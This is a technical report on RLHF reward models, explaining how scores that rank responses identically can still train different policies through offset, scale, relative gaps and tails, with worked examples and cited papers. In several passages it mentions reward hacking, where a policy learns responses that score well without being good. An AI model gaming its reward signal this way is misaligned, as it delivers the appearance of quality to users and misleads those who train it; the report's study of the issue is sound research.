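# Reward models that rank responses alike but score them differently, and the policies they train

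## What does a reward model's score do in training, and what does pairwise accuracy leave out?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good the response is. During training, a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Before using a reward model, developers usually check its pairwise accuracy, which is the share of labelled response pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Accuracy depends only on which score in each pair is higher, but the training algorithm uses the scores' numerical values. Two reward models with the same accuracy, or even the same ranking of every response, might therefore train noticeably different language models.

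### From comparisons to scores

The full procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. The second step uses comparisons because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their example from a public dataset, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking recent sources. The user prefers the second answer, and the label records that choice but not how much better the second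 answer was.

To get from such labels to scores, developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small one that produces a single number. They then assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response depends only on the score gap, the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

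Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the reward model and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, that amounts to minimizing

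$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The training loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, 0.05 when it scores it 3 points higher, and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point lower. The size of the gap therefore affects how the reward model learns, but not its pairwise accuracy.

One feature of the scores has no effect on this loss at all. Add to every score a constant $C(x)$ that may differ from prompt to prompt but is the same for all responses to one prompt. The gap becomes

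$$\big[r(x,y_c) + C(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_r) + C(x)\big] = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

and the loss stays exactly where it was, on every pair. No quantity of preference data can determine $C(x)$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, puts this as a proposition and draws the consequence that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is not thereby better than a response that scores 2 on another.

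Pairwise labels don't determine the offset $C(x)$. This is mostly harmless, but it causes trouble when someone combines several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own $C(x)$. They add a small penalty on the square of $r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r)$, which sets a common convention by pulling the average of each pair's scores towards zero.

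### From scores to a trained policy

In reinforcement learning the language model in training goes by the name of policy, written $\pi$: a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The standard objective is expected reward minus a cost for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

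The KL divergence is the average, over responses that the new policy writes, of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence. Developers include this penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts far enough from the reference tends to produce responses that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. The free constant $C(x)$ does not change which policy is best, since it shifts the expected reward of every policy by the same amount. The other properties of the scores do not cancel in this way, because the objective weighs the average score against the KL divergence at a fixed rate.

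In practice, algorithms climb this objective step by step. They sample responses from the current policy, compute for each one an advantage (how far its reward lies above or below some baseline), and shift probability towards responses with positive advantage and away from the others. The common algorithms differ mainly in the baseline:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes its baseline from a second network that predicts the reward still to come. It also clips each update, so that the policy gains nothing from moving too far in one step.
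- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does without the second network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also samples a group, subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation.

The algorithms also differ in where they apply the KL penalty. Lambert notes that PPO and RLOO implementations usually subtract it from the reward before computing advantages, while GRPO implementations usually keep it as a separate term in the loss. This determines whether dividing the rewards by some number also divides the penalty.

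Best-of-n involves no training. The policy generates $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so two reward models that rank all responses identically will always select the same one (ties aside). PPO, RLOO and GRPO do not guarantee the same result for two such reward models.

### Score geometry

This report uses "score geometry" to mean everything about the scores except their order. It has four parts: the offset (the zero level), the scale (the overall size of the gaps), the relative gaps (how large one gap is compared with another) and the tails (how extreme the scores of unusual responses are). The table below shows made-up scores for five responses to one prompt. Suppose the policy often writes A, B, C and D, but writes E only about once in ten thousand attempts.

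| Reward model | A | B | C | D | E (rare) | Implied chance that people prefer D to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 73% |
| Different offset | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 73% |
| Different scale | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 95% |
| Different relative gaps | 0 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3 | 4 | 52% |
| Different tail | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 40 | 73% |

All five reward models put the responses in the same order, but they can give them different advantages in training. Suppose RLOO samples A, B, C and D. Under the baseline model, D scores 3 and the other three average 1, so D's advantage is 2. Changing the offset leaves that at 2, while tripling the scale raises it to 6 and makes the push toward D three times as strong. Changing the relative gaps also leaves D's advantage at 2, but it raises C's from 0.67 to 1.87, so training favours C almost as strongly as D. The long tail has no effect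 unless E is sampled. If E takes D's place, its advantage is 3 under the baseline model and 39 under the model with the long tail. That difference can't be predicted from the ranking, and whether a single push of that size matters depends on clipping, normalization and how often E appears.

Real reward models differ in these respects much more than the toy ones do. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, took ten high-ranking open models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary (about 128,000 or 256,000, depending on the model) as an answer. Mean scores ranged from −30.4 to 16.6, and variances from under 0.001 to 12.0. Every distribution had a longer upper tail, though the skew ranged from slight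 to strong. Two versions of one developer's model, ranked third and fifth on the leaderboard, had variances of 1.0 and 12.0.

A policy would never write most single tokens as a reply, so these figures don't measure the reward variance that matters in training, which is the variance over responses the current policy is likely to give. They do show that a model's leaderboard position carries little information about the scale of its scores. The ten models also ranked the tokens differently. One scored "LOVE" highest and another, from the same developer, scored "freedom" highest, so the comparison doesn't separate differences in how the scores are spaced from differences in ranking.

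### What accuracy measures

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a definition that makes the omission plain. Let $r_G$ be the ground-truth reward, the reward that stands for what people really want. For a prompt $x$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs of responses, the accuracy of $r$ is

$$\mathrm{acc}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{sign}(r(x,y) - r(x,y')) = \mathrm{sign}(r_G(x,y) - r_G(x,y'))\big]\Big]$$

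The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two signs match and 0 otherwise. In practice, human labels stand in for the sign of the ground-truth gap. A gap with the correct sign counts the same whether it is 0.01 or 10, and so does a gap with the wrong sign, whatever its size. All five models in the table have the same accuracy on any set of pairs drawn from A to E, whatever the labels are.

Newer benchmarks have made the test harder. The original RewardBench compares one chosen response with one rejected response, so guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses one correct response among four, which lowers that to 25%. *RMGAP* (2026) reports pairwise accuracy, a stricter best-of-N accuracy that requires the preferred response to beat every alternative, and a measure of whether rankings hold when the prompt is paraphrased. All of these measures still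 depend only on how the reward model orders responses. Accuracy also remains the usual way to compare models. *RightDiff* (November 2026), which studies reward models that write out their judgements, ranks its competitors by average accuracy on RewardBench and another benchmark, RM-Bench.

The partial exception is Ties, a subset of RewardBench 2 with 102 of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts. These are questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. Ties can therefore detect odd relative gaps, but not differences in offset or scale, because adding 10 to all the scores or tripling them would not change the result.

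### Equal accuracy, equal order, equal ranking

People who call two reward models equally good may mean any of several things, and it matters a lot which one they mean.

Equal accuracy is the weakest form of agreement between two reward models. Suppose each is right on 70% of the test pairs, with no tied scores. If both are wrong on a share $w$ of the pairs, each is wrong alone on $30\% - w$, so they disagree on $60\% - 2w$. The disagreement ranges from 0%, when they make the same mistakes, to 60%, when their mistakes never overlap. It is 42% if their mistakes are statistically independent. Even at 90% accuracy, two models can disagree on a fifth of the pairs.

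Real reward models can have nearly the same accuracy and still rank responses differently. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. On a summarization task, the smallest models averaged 65.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Yet when two of them from different pretraining runs were used to pick the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. The same was true at larger sizes and on a dialogue task. Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, so the models must have ranked the summaries differently, not just spaced their scores differently.

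Two reward models with the same accuracy can also make mistakes that affect training by different amounts. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy with a single prompt, that a wrong reward on a response the starting policy hardly ever writes has a negligible effect on training over a limited time. Of two models with 70% accuracy, one might make its mistakes on such responses and the other on responses the policy often writes.

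Two reward models match more closely if they rank every benchmark pair the same way, including the pairs they both get wrong. This rules out the 60% scenario on the benchmark pairs, but the models may still disagree on other responses, and the policy will write many of those. Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark pairs often come from other language models, whereas training applies the reward model only to the policy's own output. As training proceeds, that output may also shift toward kinds of responses that were rare or absent in the preference data, a problem that Liu and colleagues treat as central to reward hacking.

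In the strictest kind of agreement, two reward models rank all possible responses to each prompt in the same order. One model's scores are then a monotone (order-preserving) transformation of the other's, and the transformation may differ from prompt to prompt. The five models in the table agree in this way on their five responses. Because the rankings are identical, any difference between policies trained on such models, apart from random variation in sampling, must come from score geometry.

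Experiments with separately trained reward models mostly compare models with equal or similar accuracy. When the resulting policies diverge, the cause may be a difference in the models' rankings, in the geometry of their scores, or in both. If the models order the responses in a test set identically, that rules out a ranking difference only for those responses. Two separately trained networks are very unlikely to agree on the order of everything a language model could write, so the evidence about models with the same full ranking comes from mathematics and from experiments that transform the scores of a single reward model.

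## If two reward models rank every response the same way, do they define the same best policy?

Two reward models that rank every response the same way usually define different best policies. When the training objective includes a KL penalty, the best policy depends on the size of every gap between scores, so the two models share a best policy only if their gaps also match. Best-of-n selection is the most useful exception.

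### The best policy for a given set of scores

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The problem is to choose probabilities $\pi(y)$, summing to 1, that maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another can't raise the total. The marginal value of extra probability must therefore be the same number, $c$, for every response. Differentiating with respect to $\pi(y)$ gives that marginal value:

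$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) = c$$

Solving for $\log \pi(y)$ gives $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. Exponentiating, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1, yields

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

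*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation and describes the result as the starting policy, exponentially tilted by the reward. Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. For two responses to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$$

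The right side contains only the gap, so the per-prompt offset $C(x)$ again cancels. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for a closely related objective with an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty.

If we know the starting policy, the optimal policy and $\beta$, we can take logarithms of the equation to recover the reward gap between any two responses that the starting policy can produce. Two reward models therefore share an optimal policy at a given $\beta$ exactly when all these gaps agree, which means that their scores differ only by an offset $C(x)$.

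This formula describes an ideal endpoint, assuming that the policy can represent any probability distribution and that the KL penalty applies to whole responses. As Zhang and Ba (2026) explain in *EMA Policy Gradient*, GRPO instead penalizes each token for its own divergence but not for the divergence it leads to later in the response. The two penalties push the policy in different directions, so even a perfectly executed GRPO run may not end at $\pi^*$.

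### A worked example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which the starting policy produces with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let $\beta$ be 1. If the scores are 0, 1 and 2, the multipliers are $e^0 = 1$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^2 \approx 7.39$. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to 2.79. Dividing each product by that sum gives the first row of this table.

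| Scores for A, B, C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | KL from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 0, 1.9, 2 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 0, 3, 6 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.29 |

All three sets of scores rank C first, B second and A last. Raising B's score from 1 to 1.9 keeps that order but makes B the most likely response instead of C. B starts out 1.5 times as likely as C, so C must outscore B by more than $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$ points to become the more likely of the two. C leads by 1 point under the first set of scores and by only 0.1 under the second.

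The policies in the first two rows are also about equally far from the starting policy, with a KL divergence of 0.32 each, but they have moved towards different responses. The third set of scores takes the policy further, and almost all of the probability ends up on C.

### Scale is a change of beta, and relative gaps are not

The scores 0, 3 and 6 are three times 0, 1 and 2. The optimal policy depends on score and $\beta$ only through their ratio, as Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, so tripling every score has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 3. A developer who switches to a reward model with tripled scores will get the third row of the table instead of the first, unless they also triple $\beta$.

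That makes overall scale a fairly harmless difference, at least for the optimum. Developers who tune $\beta$ separately for each reward model will largely compensate for it without trying. Scale also doesn't matter to developers who set a limit on KL divergence and look for the highest-scoring policy within it, because multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change which policy that is.

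Tuning $\beta$ can't compensate for different relative gaps between scores. With the scores 0, 1 and 2, A is the most likely response when $\beta$ is large, and C is the most likely when $\beta$ is small. B is never the most likely, and its probability never exceeds 0.32, so no value of $\beta$ gives the 0.50 in the second row. The next table lists the probabilities of A, B and C in that order.

| $\beta$ | Scores 0, 1, 2 | Scores 0, 1.9, 2 |
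|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46, 0.31, 0.23 | 0.45, 0.33, 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 0.13, 0.50, 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.36, 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |

Each column shows a family of policies that varies with $\beta$. Both families begin at the starting policy and end at "always C", but they pass through different policies in between. Practical settings of $\beta$ lie in this middle range, because training is meant to change the policy and few people want it to give a single response every time.

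Scale stops being benign when it varies from prompt to prompt, because a single $\beta$ can't correct for several different factors at once. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues supply a case where such variation is useful. Consider tasks with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The usual objective favours a high chance of success on a single attempt. The pass@k objective favours a high chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. They prove that the optimal policy for pass@k is the same as the optimal policy for the usual objective after multiplying the reward on each prompt by

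$$k\,(1 - p^*)^{k-1}$$

where $p^*$ is the chance of success on that prompt under the optimal policy. This multiplier is positive, so correct answers still rank above wrong ones on every prompt.

Solving their equation for $\beta = 0.5$ and $k = 4$ shows how large the effect of the rescaling is. On a prompt where the starting policy succeeds half the time, the usual optimum succeeds 88% of the time and the pass@4 optimum 61%. On a prompt where the starting policy succeeds 5% of the time, the usual optimum succeeds 28% of the time and the pass@4 optimum 34%. The multipliers are about 0.23 on the easy prompt and 1.14 on the hard one. A reward model whose scores were more spread out on some prompts than on others would cause a similar but unintended shift in training effort.

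### A ranking of responses does not rank policies

A policy assigns probabilities to responses, and training compares policies by their average scores. For example, one policy might always give response B, while another gives A half the time and C the other half. If A, B and C score 0, 1 and 2, both policies average 1. If B scores 1.9 instead, the first policy wins by 1.9 to 1, and if B scores 0.1, it loses by 0.1 to 1. The responses rank in the same order in all three cases, so that order alone doesn't determine which of the two policies is better.

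The ranking alone settles some comparisons between policies. If one policy differs from another only by moving probability from lower-ranked responses to higher-ranked ones, it has the higher average score, whatever the gaps between scores. "Always C" beats both of the policies above for this reason. But "always C" incurs a large KL penalty, and once that penalty outweighs the gain in reward, the choice is between mixtures of responses that the ranking alone can't order.

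John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that two utility functions rank all lotteries alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, which is a stronger condition than ranking the outcomes alike. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend this result to rewards in reinforcement learning. For language models, it means that two reward models rank all policies by average score in the same way only if one model's scores equal the other's multiplied by a positive factor, which is the same for all prompts, plus an offset that can vary by prompt.

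The common factor matters because a policy answers many prompts, and improving its answer to one may worsen its answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, illustrate this with two language models and three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while the other has slightly better style on the remaining two. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but it is much worse overall if the medical correction is worth 100 units and each improvement in style is worth 0.2. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that receives only pairwise choices can select the most preferred model from every possible set of feasible models.

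This theorem depends on the limit on which policies are feasible. If a policy could give the ideal response to every prompt, it would face no trade-offs, and the ranking within each prompt would be enough to determine the best policy. Trade-offs arise because a network has finite capacity and has to stay near its starting point. Whitfill and Slocum looked for them in a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The overall loss on 100 validation examples fell, but for 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it began. A higher loss is only indirect evidence of worse responses, but it suggests that training improved responses to some prompts at the expense of others.

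### Does a reward model need only the order?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that two reward models with the same ranking define the same best policy. They reason that a reward model's purpose is to find good responses, so it only needs to learn the true reward up to a monotone transformation. Such a transformation may distort the implied preference probabilities, but they hold that it won't affect the results of optimization. They name sampling-based optimization and contextual bandits (problems in which an agent picks one action for each situation it meets) as settings where this is true.

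Because they no longer need accurate probabilities, they can also drop the Bradley-Terry model and train ordinary classifiers instead. A classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether annotators preferred it, and they use its output as the score. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models. In each test the reward model picked the best of 500 responses, and a stronger reward model, which had also supplied the training labels, evaluated the pick. The classifiers did better overall, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, where Bradley-Terry models did better.

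This is good evidence about which method learns the better ordering, but it can't support the wider claim about optimization, because best-of-n selection uses only the order. Sun and colleagues chose best-of-n partly because running PPO in every setup would have taken too many resources. The three-response example is a counterexample to the wider claim for training with a KL penalty. By contrast, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) observe in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that monotone transformations preserve the ranking but change the resulting policy, so developers can look for the transformation that works best (theirs is a log-sigmoid).

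Two reward models that rank every response the same way also define the same best policy when training has no KL penalty and runs all the way to the optimum. *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, a 2026 paper on image generators, derives that as $\beta$ approaches zero, all of the probability collects on the top-scoring output. Two reward models therefore have the same limit if they agree on the best response to each prompt, even if they rank the other responses differently.

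This is only partly reassuring for language models, because without a KL penalty the top-scoring response is likely to be a case of reward hacking. The argument also depends on two assumptions that often fail.

One assumption is that training can reach any policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers outputs that are either valid or invalid, so all the valid ones tie for the top score. In theory, as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum is the starting policy restricted to valid outputs, with their variety intact. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution. Among the policies it can represent, those with the highest share of valid outputs tend to concentrate on just a few, and when $\beta$ is small, a slight advantage in validity outweighs any further departure from the starting policy. The paper therefore predicts a collapse onto a handful of outputs,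 which cannot be identified from the ranking.

The argument also assumes that the policy controls everything that happens. Skalse and colleagues note that purely ordinal data is insufficient in stochastic environments, where the same action can have different outcomes. This problem arises in long conversations, because the user's replies are unpredictable, and in tasks where the model calls a tool that may fail, but not in a single response to a single prompt. Suppose one action reliably leads to outcome B, while another leads to A or C with equal chance. The agent must then choose between "always B" and "half A, half C" even with no KL penalty.

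### When beta is small but not zero

In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) give a more precise result about how much the spacing of scores matters as $\beta$ shrinks. They replace each score with its quantile, the share of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response at quantile 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of those responses. Quantiles depend on the order of the responses and on the starting policy, but not on the gaps between the original scores. Matrenok and colleagues then apply an increasing function $f$ to the quantile and ask how much the choice of $f$ affects the optimal policy.

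They prove that, for two such functions, the KL divergence between the optimal policies falls at least in proportion to $\beta$. The result has several conditions:

- The original scores must be fine-grained enough to treat as continuous.
- Each function must be smooth, strictly increasing and finite everywhere from quantile 0 to quantile 1.
- Each function must have a positive slope at quantile 1. (A similar result holds for pairs of functions that are both flat there to the same degree.)
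- $\beta$ must be adjusted for the slopes. If one function is twice as steep as the other at quantile 1, it needs twice the $\beta$.

This happens because, at a small $\beta$, nearly all of the optimal policy's probability lies close to quantile 1, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Straight lines differ only in offset, which has no effect, and in slope, which adjusting $\beta$ removes.

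The rewards $f(t) = t$ and $f(t) = t^2$, where $t$ is a response's quantile, illustrate the convergence. The second is twice as steep at $t = 1$, so it gets twice the $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ for $t$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for $t^2$, the optimal policies put 63% and 55% of their probability on the top tenth of the starting policy's responses. With both values of $\beta$ ten times smaller, they put 63.2% and 62.6% on the top hundredth.

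The theorem does not cover every pair of reward models with the same ranking. Any reward model's raw scores are an increasing function of their own quantiles, but the theorem excludes functions that grow without limit near quantile 1, as happens when scores have a long upper tail. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy's average score is then 10 standard deviations above the starting policy's, a level that fewer than one in $10^{23}$ of the starting policy's responses would reach. Using plain quantiles as the reward keeps the responses in the same order. With the same $\beta$, however, the optimal policy then puts more than a third of its probability on responses outside the starting policy's top tenth. Matrenok and colleagues report that the reward distributions in their own experiments have a right tail.

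Matrenok and colleagues also draw on earlier work to relate best-of-n to the KL-penalized optimum. If $f$ is the logarithm, the optimal policy gives each response the probability it would have as the best of $N$ samples, where $N = 1/\beta + 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, that is the best of 11. So even best-of-n corresponds to one particular spacing of the scores. In preliminary experiments, the logarithm did slightly worse than the plain quantile. They attribute such differences to the course of training, since real runs rarely reach the optimum.

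### Which changes of reward are always safe

Research on reinforcement learning asked this question well before language models came into it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, wanted to know when a designer can add extra rewards to speed up learning without changing which policy is optimal. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is safe. So is potential-based shaping, in which the designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state $s$ and adds

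$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of addition can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment in question.

In text generation, a state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, so $\Phi$ assigns a number to every partial response. Over a complete response, the shaping terms telescope because each intermediate $\Phi$ is added once and subtracted once. If $\Phi$ is zero for finished responses, the terms sum to $-\Phi(x)$, where $x$ is the prompt alone. This sum is the same for every response to the prompt, so it is another per-prompt offset. Shaping can therefore change when the reward arrives during a response without changing the comparison between whole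 responses.

Skalse and colleagues extended this analysis to other kinds of policy, including those that maximize reward plus an entropy bonus of fixed weight. They show that shaping and changes that leave every action's expected reward the same preserve the optimal policy in this case, but multiplying the reward by a constant can change it. Similarly, with a KL penalty, rescaling the reward preserves the optimal policy only if $\beta$ changes with it. The table below restates these results for a language model that gives one response to each prompt.

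| What must stay the same | Changes to the scores that guarantee it |
|---|---|
| The response that best-of-n selects | Any order-preserving transformation, which may differ from prompt to prompt |
| The best policy with no KL penalty, if training can reach any policy | Any change that leaves the top response to each prompt in place |
| The ranking of all policies by average score | A per-prompt offset, and one positive factor for all prompts |
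| The best policy with a KL penalty and a fixed $\beta$ | A per-prompt offset |
| The family of best policies that $\beta$ can select from | A per-prompt offset, and one positive factor for all prompts |

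## Where do the sizes of score gaps come from, and do they match how strongly people prefer a response?

With a KL penalty, the best policy depends on the size of every score gap, but a pairwise label records only which response won. The sizes come partly from how often people disagree about similar pairs, and partly from choices that have nothing to do with preferences, such as how long training lasts and which responses annotators compare. A gap can be a good estimate of the share of people who prefer a response, at least for responses like those in the training data, but it is a much poorer guide to how much better they think the response is.

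### Why the loss keeps pushing scores apart

The Bradley-Terry loss on one pair is $\log(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the gap in favour of the preferred response. It falls as $g$ grows but never reaches zero.

| Gap | Implied chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response | Loss | Push towards a larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

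The last column shows how fast the loss falls as the gap widens. This rate equals $1-\sigma(g)$, the probability the model still assigns to the other response being preferred.

If a reward model already orders every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores doubles every gap and lowers the loss on every pair without changing training accuracy. Each further doubling lowers the loss again, so no finite scale minimizes it. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for two related losses for graded labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Models trained with these losses also learn thresholds, the gap values that separate one grade from the next. Without regularization, the scores of preferred responses kept rising during training and those of rejected responses kept falling. Penalizing large thresholds made the scores level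 off, at roughly 0 to 2 for preferred responses and −1 to −2 for rejected ones on held-out data.

In an ordinary run, the growth often stops only because training does. A simplified case shows how the gap depends on time. If gradient descent could adjust the gap of a single pair directly, starting from zero, the gap after time $t$ would satisfy

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{g}}, \qquad g + e^{g} = t + 1$$

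Reaching a score gap of 1 takes 2.7 units of time, a gap of 3 takes 22, and a gap of 6 takes 408. Doubling the learning rate halves these times. Two reward models can therefore order the same pairs identically and still differ in scale because one trained for longer, at a higher learning rate or with weaker regularization. Choosing among saved versions of a model by validation accuracy, as Afsharrad and colleagues did, doesn't directly control the scale.

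Gaps also grow at different speeds on different pairs. The output layer usually computes a score as a weighted sum of the network's internal features. An update to those weights widens a pair's gap in proportion to the squared distance between the two responses' features, so responses with very different features separate faster than similar ones, regardless of how strongly people prefer one over the other. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) treats this dependence as a bias in the Bradley-Terry loss and proposes a normalization, NormBT, to counter it.

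### How disagreement and the choice of pairs set the scale

Conflicting labels do give the scale a best value. If 73% of annotators prefer A to B and 27% prefer B, the average loss is

$$-0.73\,\log\sigma(g) - 0.27\,\log\sigma(-g)$$

The average loss is smallest at a gap of $g = \log(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$. A wider gap adds more loss from the 27% of annotators who prefer B than it removes from the 73% who prefer A. In general, the gap that minimizes the loss is the log-odds of the preference, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of annotators who prefer A.

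Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a Bradley-Terry reward model recovers the true scores, including their scale, up to an additive constant. Their analysis also suggests comparing responses that are fairly close in quality, because large gaps are hard to estimate. Raising the preference probability $p$ from 50% to 51% increases the log-odds by 0.04, while raising it from 98% to 99% increases them by 0.70. The largest gaps are therefore the least certain, and they matter most to a KL-penalized policy when $\beta$ is small.

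Many datasets hold only one label per pair, so the network has to estimate how divided people are from the labels on similar pairs. If it memorizes each label instead, conflicting labels no longer limit the score gaps. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes implied probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry models, and adds a regularization term that gives the objective a finite optimum.

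Even with unlimited labels, the gaps depend on which pairs annotators see. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% of the time and A to C only 62% of the time. The log-odds are 1, 1 and 0.5. Scores can't reproduce all three, because the gap between A and C has to equal the sum of the other two gaps. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores for A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0. If they never compare A with C, the best-fitting scores are 2, 1 and 0. People's preferences and the ranking are the same in both cases, but the gaps are twice as large in the second. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that when preferences are weak, the fitted gaps are a least-squares fit to the log-odds, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The paper also shows that this fit can rank the wrong response first.

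### Do gaps track the strength of a preference?

A score gap fitted to choices reflects how many people prefer a response rather than how much they care. If everyone slightly prefers the answer without a typo, the log-odds are very large even though little is at stake. The response most people prefer can also have the lower average value. Suppose 60% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, while 40% value B at 10 and A at 0, and everyone always picks their favourite. The Bradley-Terry gap is 0.41 in A's favour, although the average value is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a general result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that when preferences depend on something missing from the reward model's input, such as who is asking, the model ranks responses by their average chance of winning a comparison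 instead of by their expected utility.

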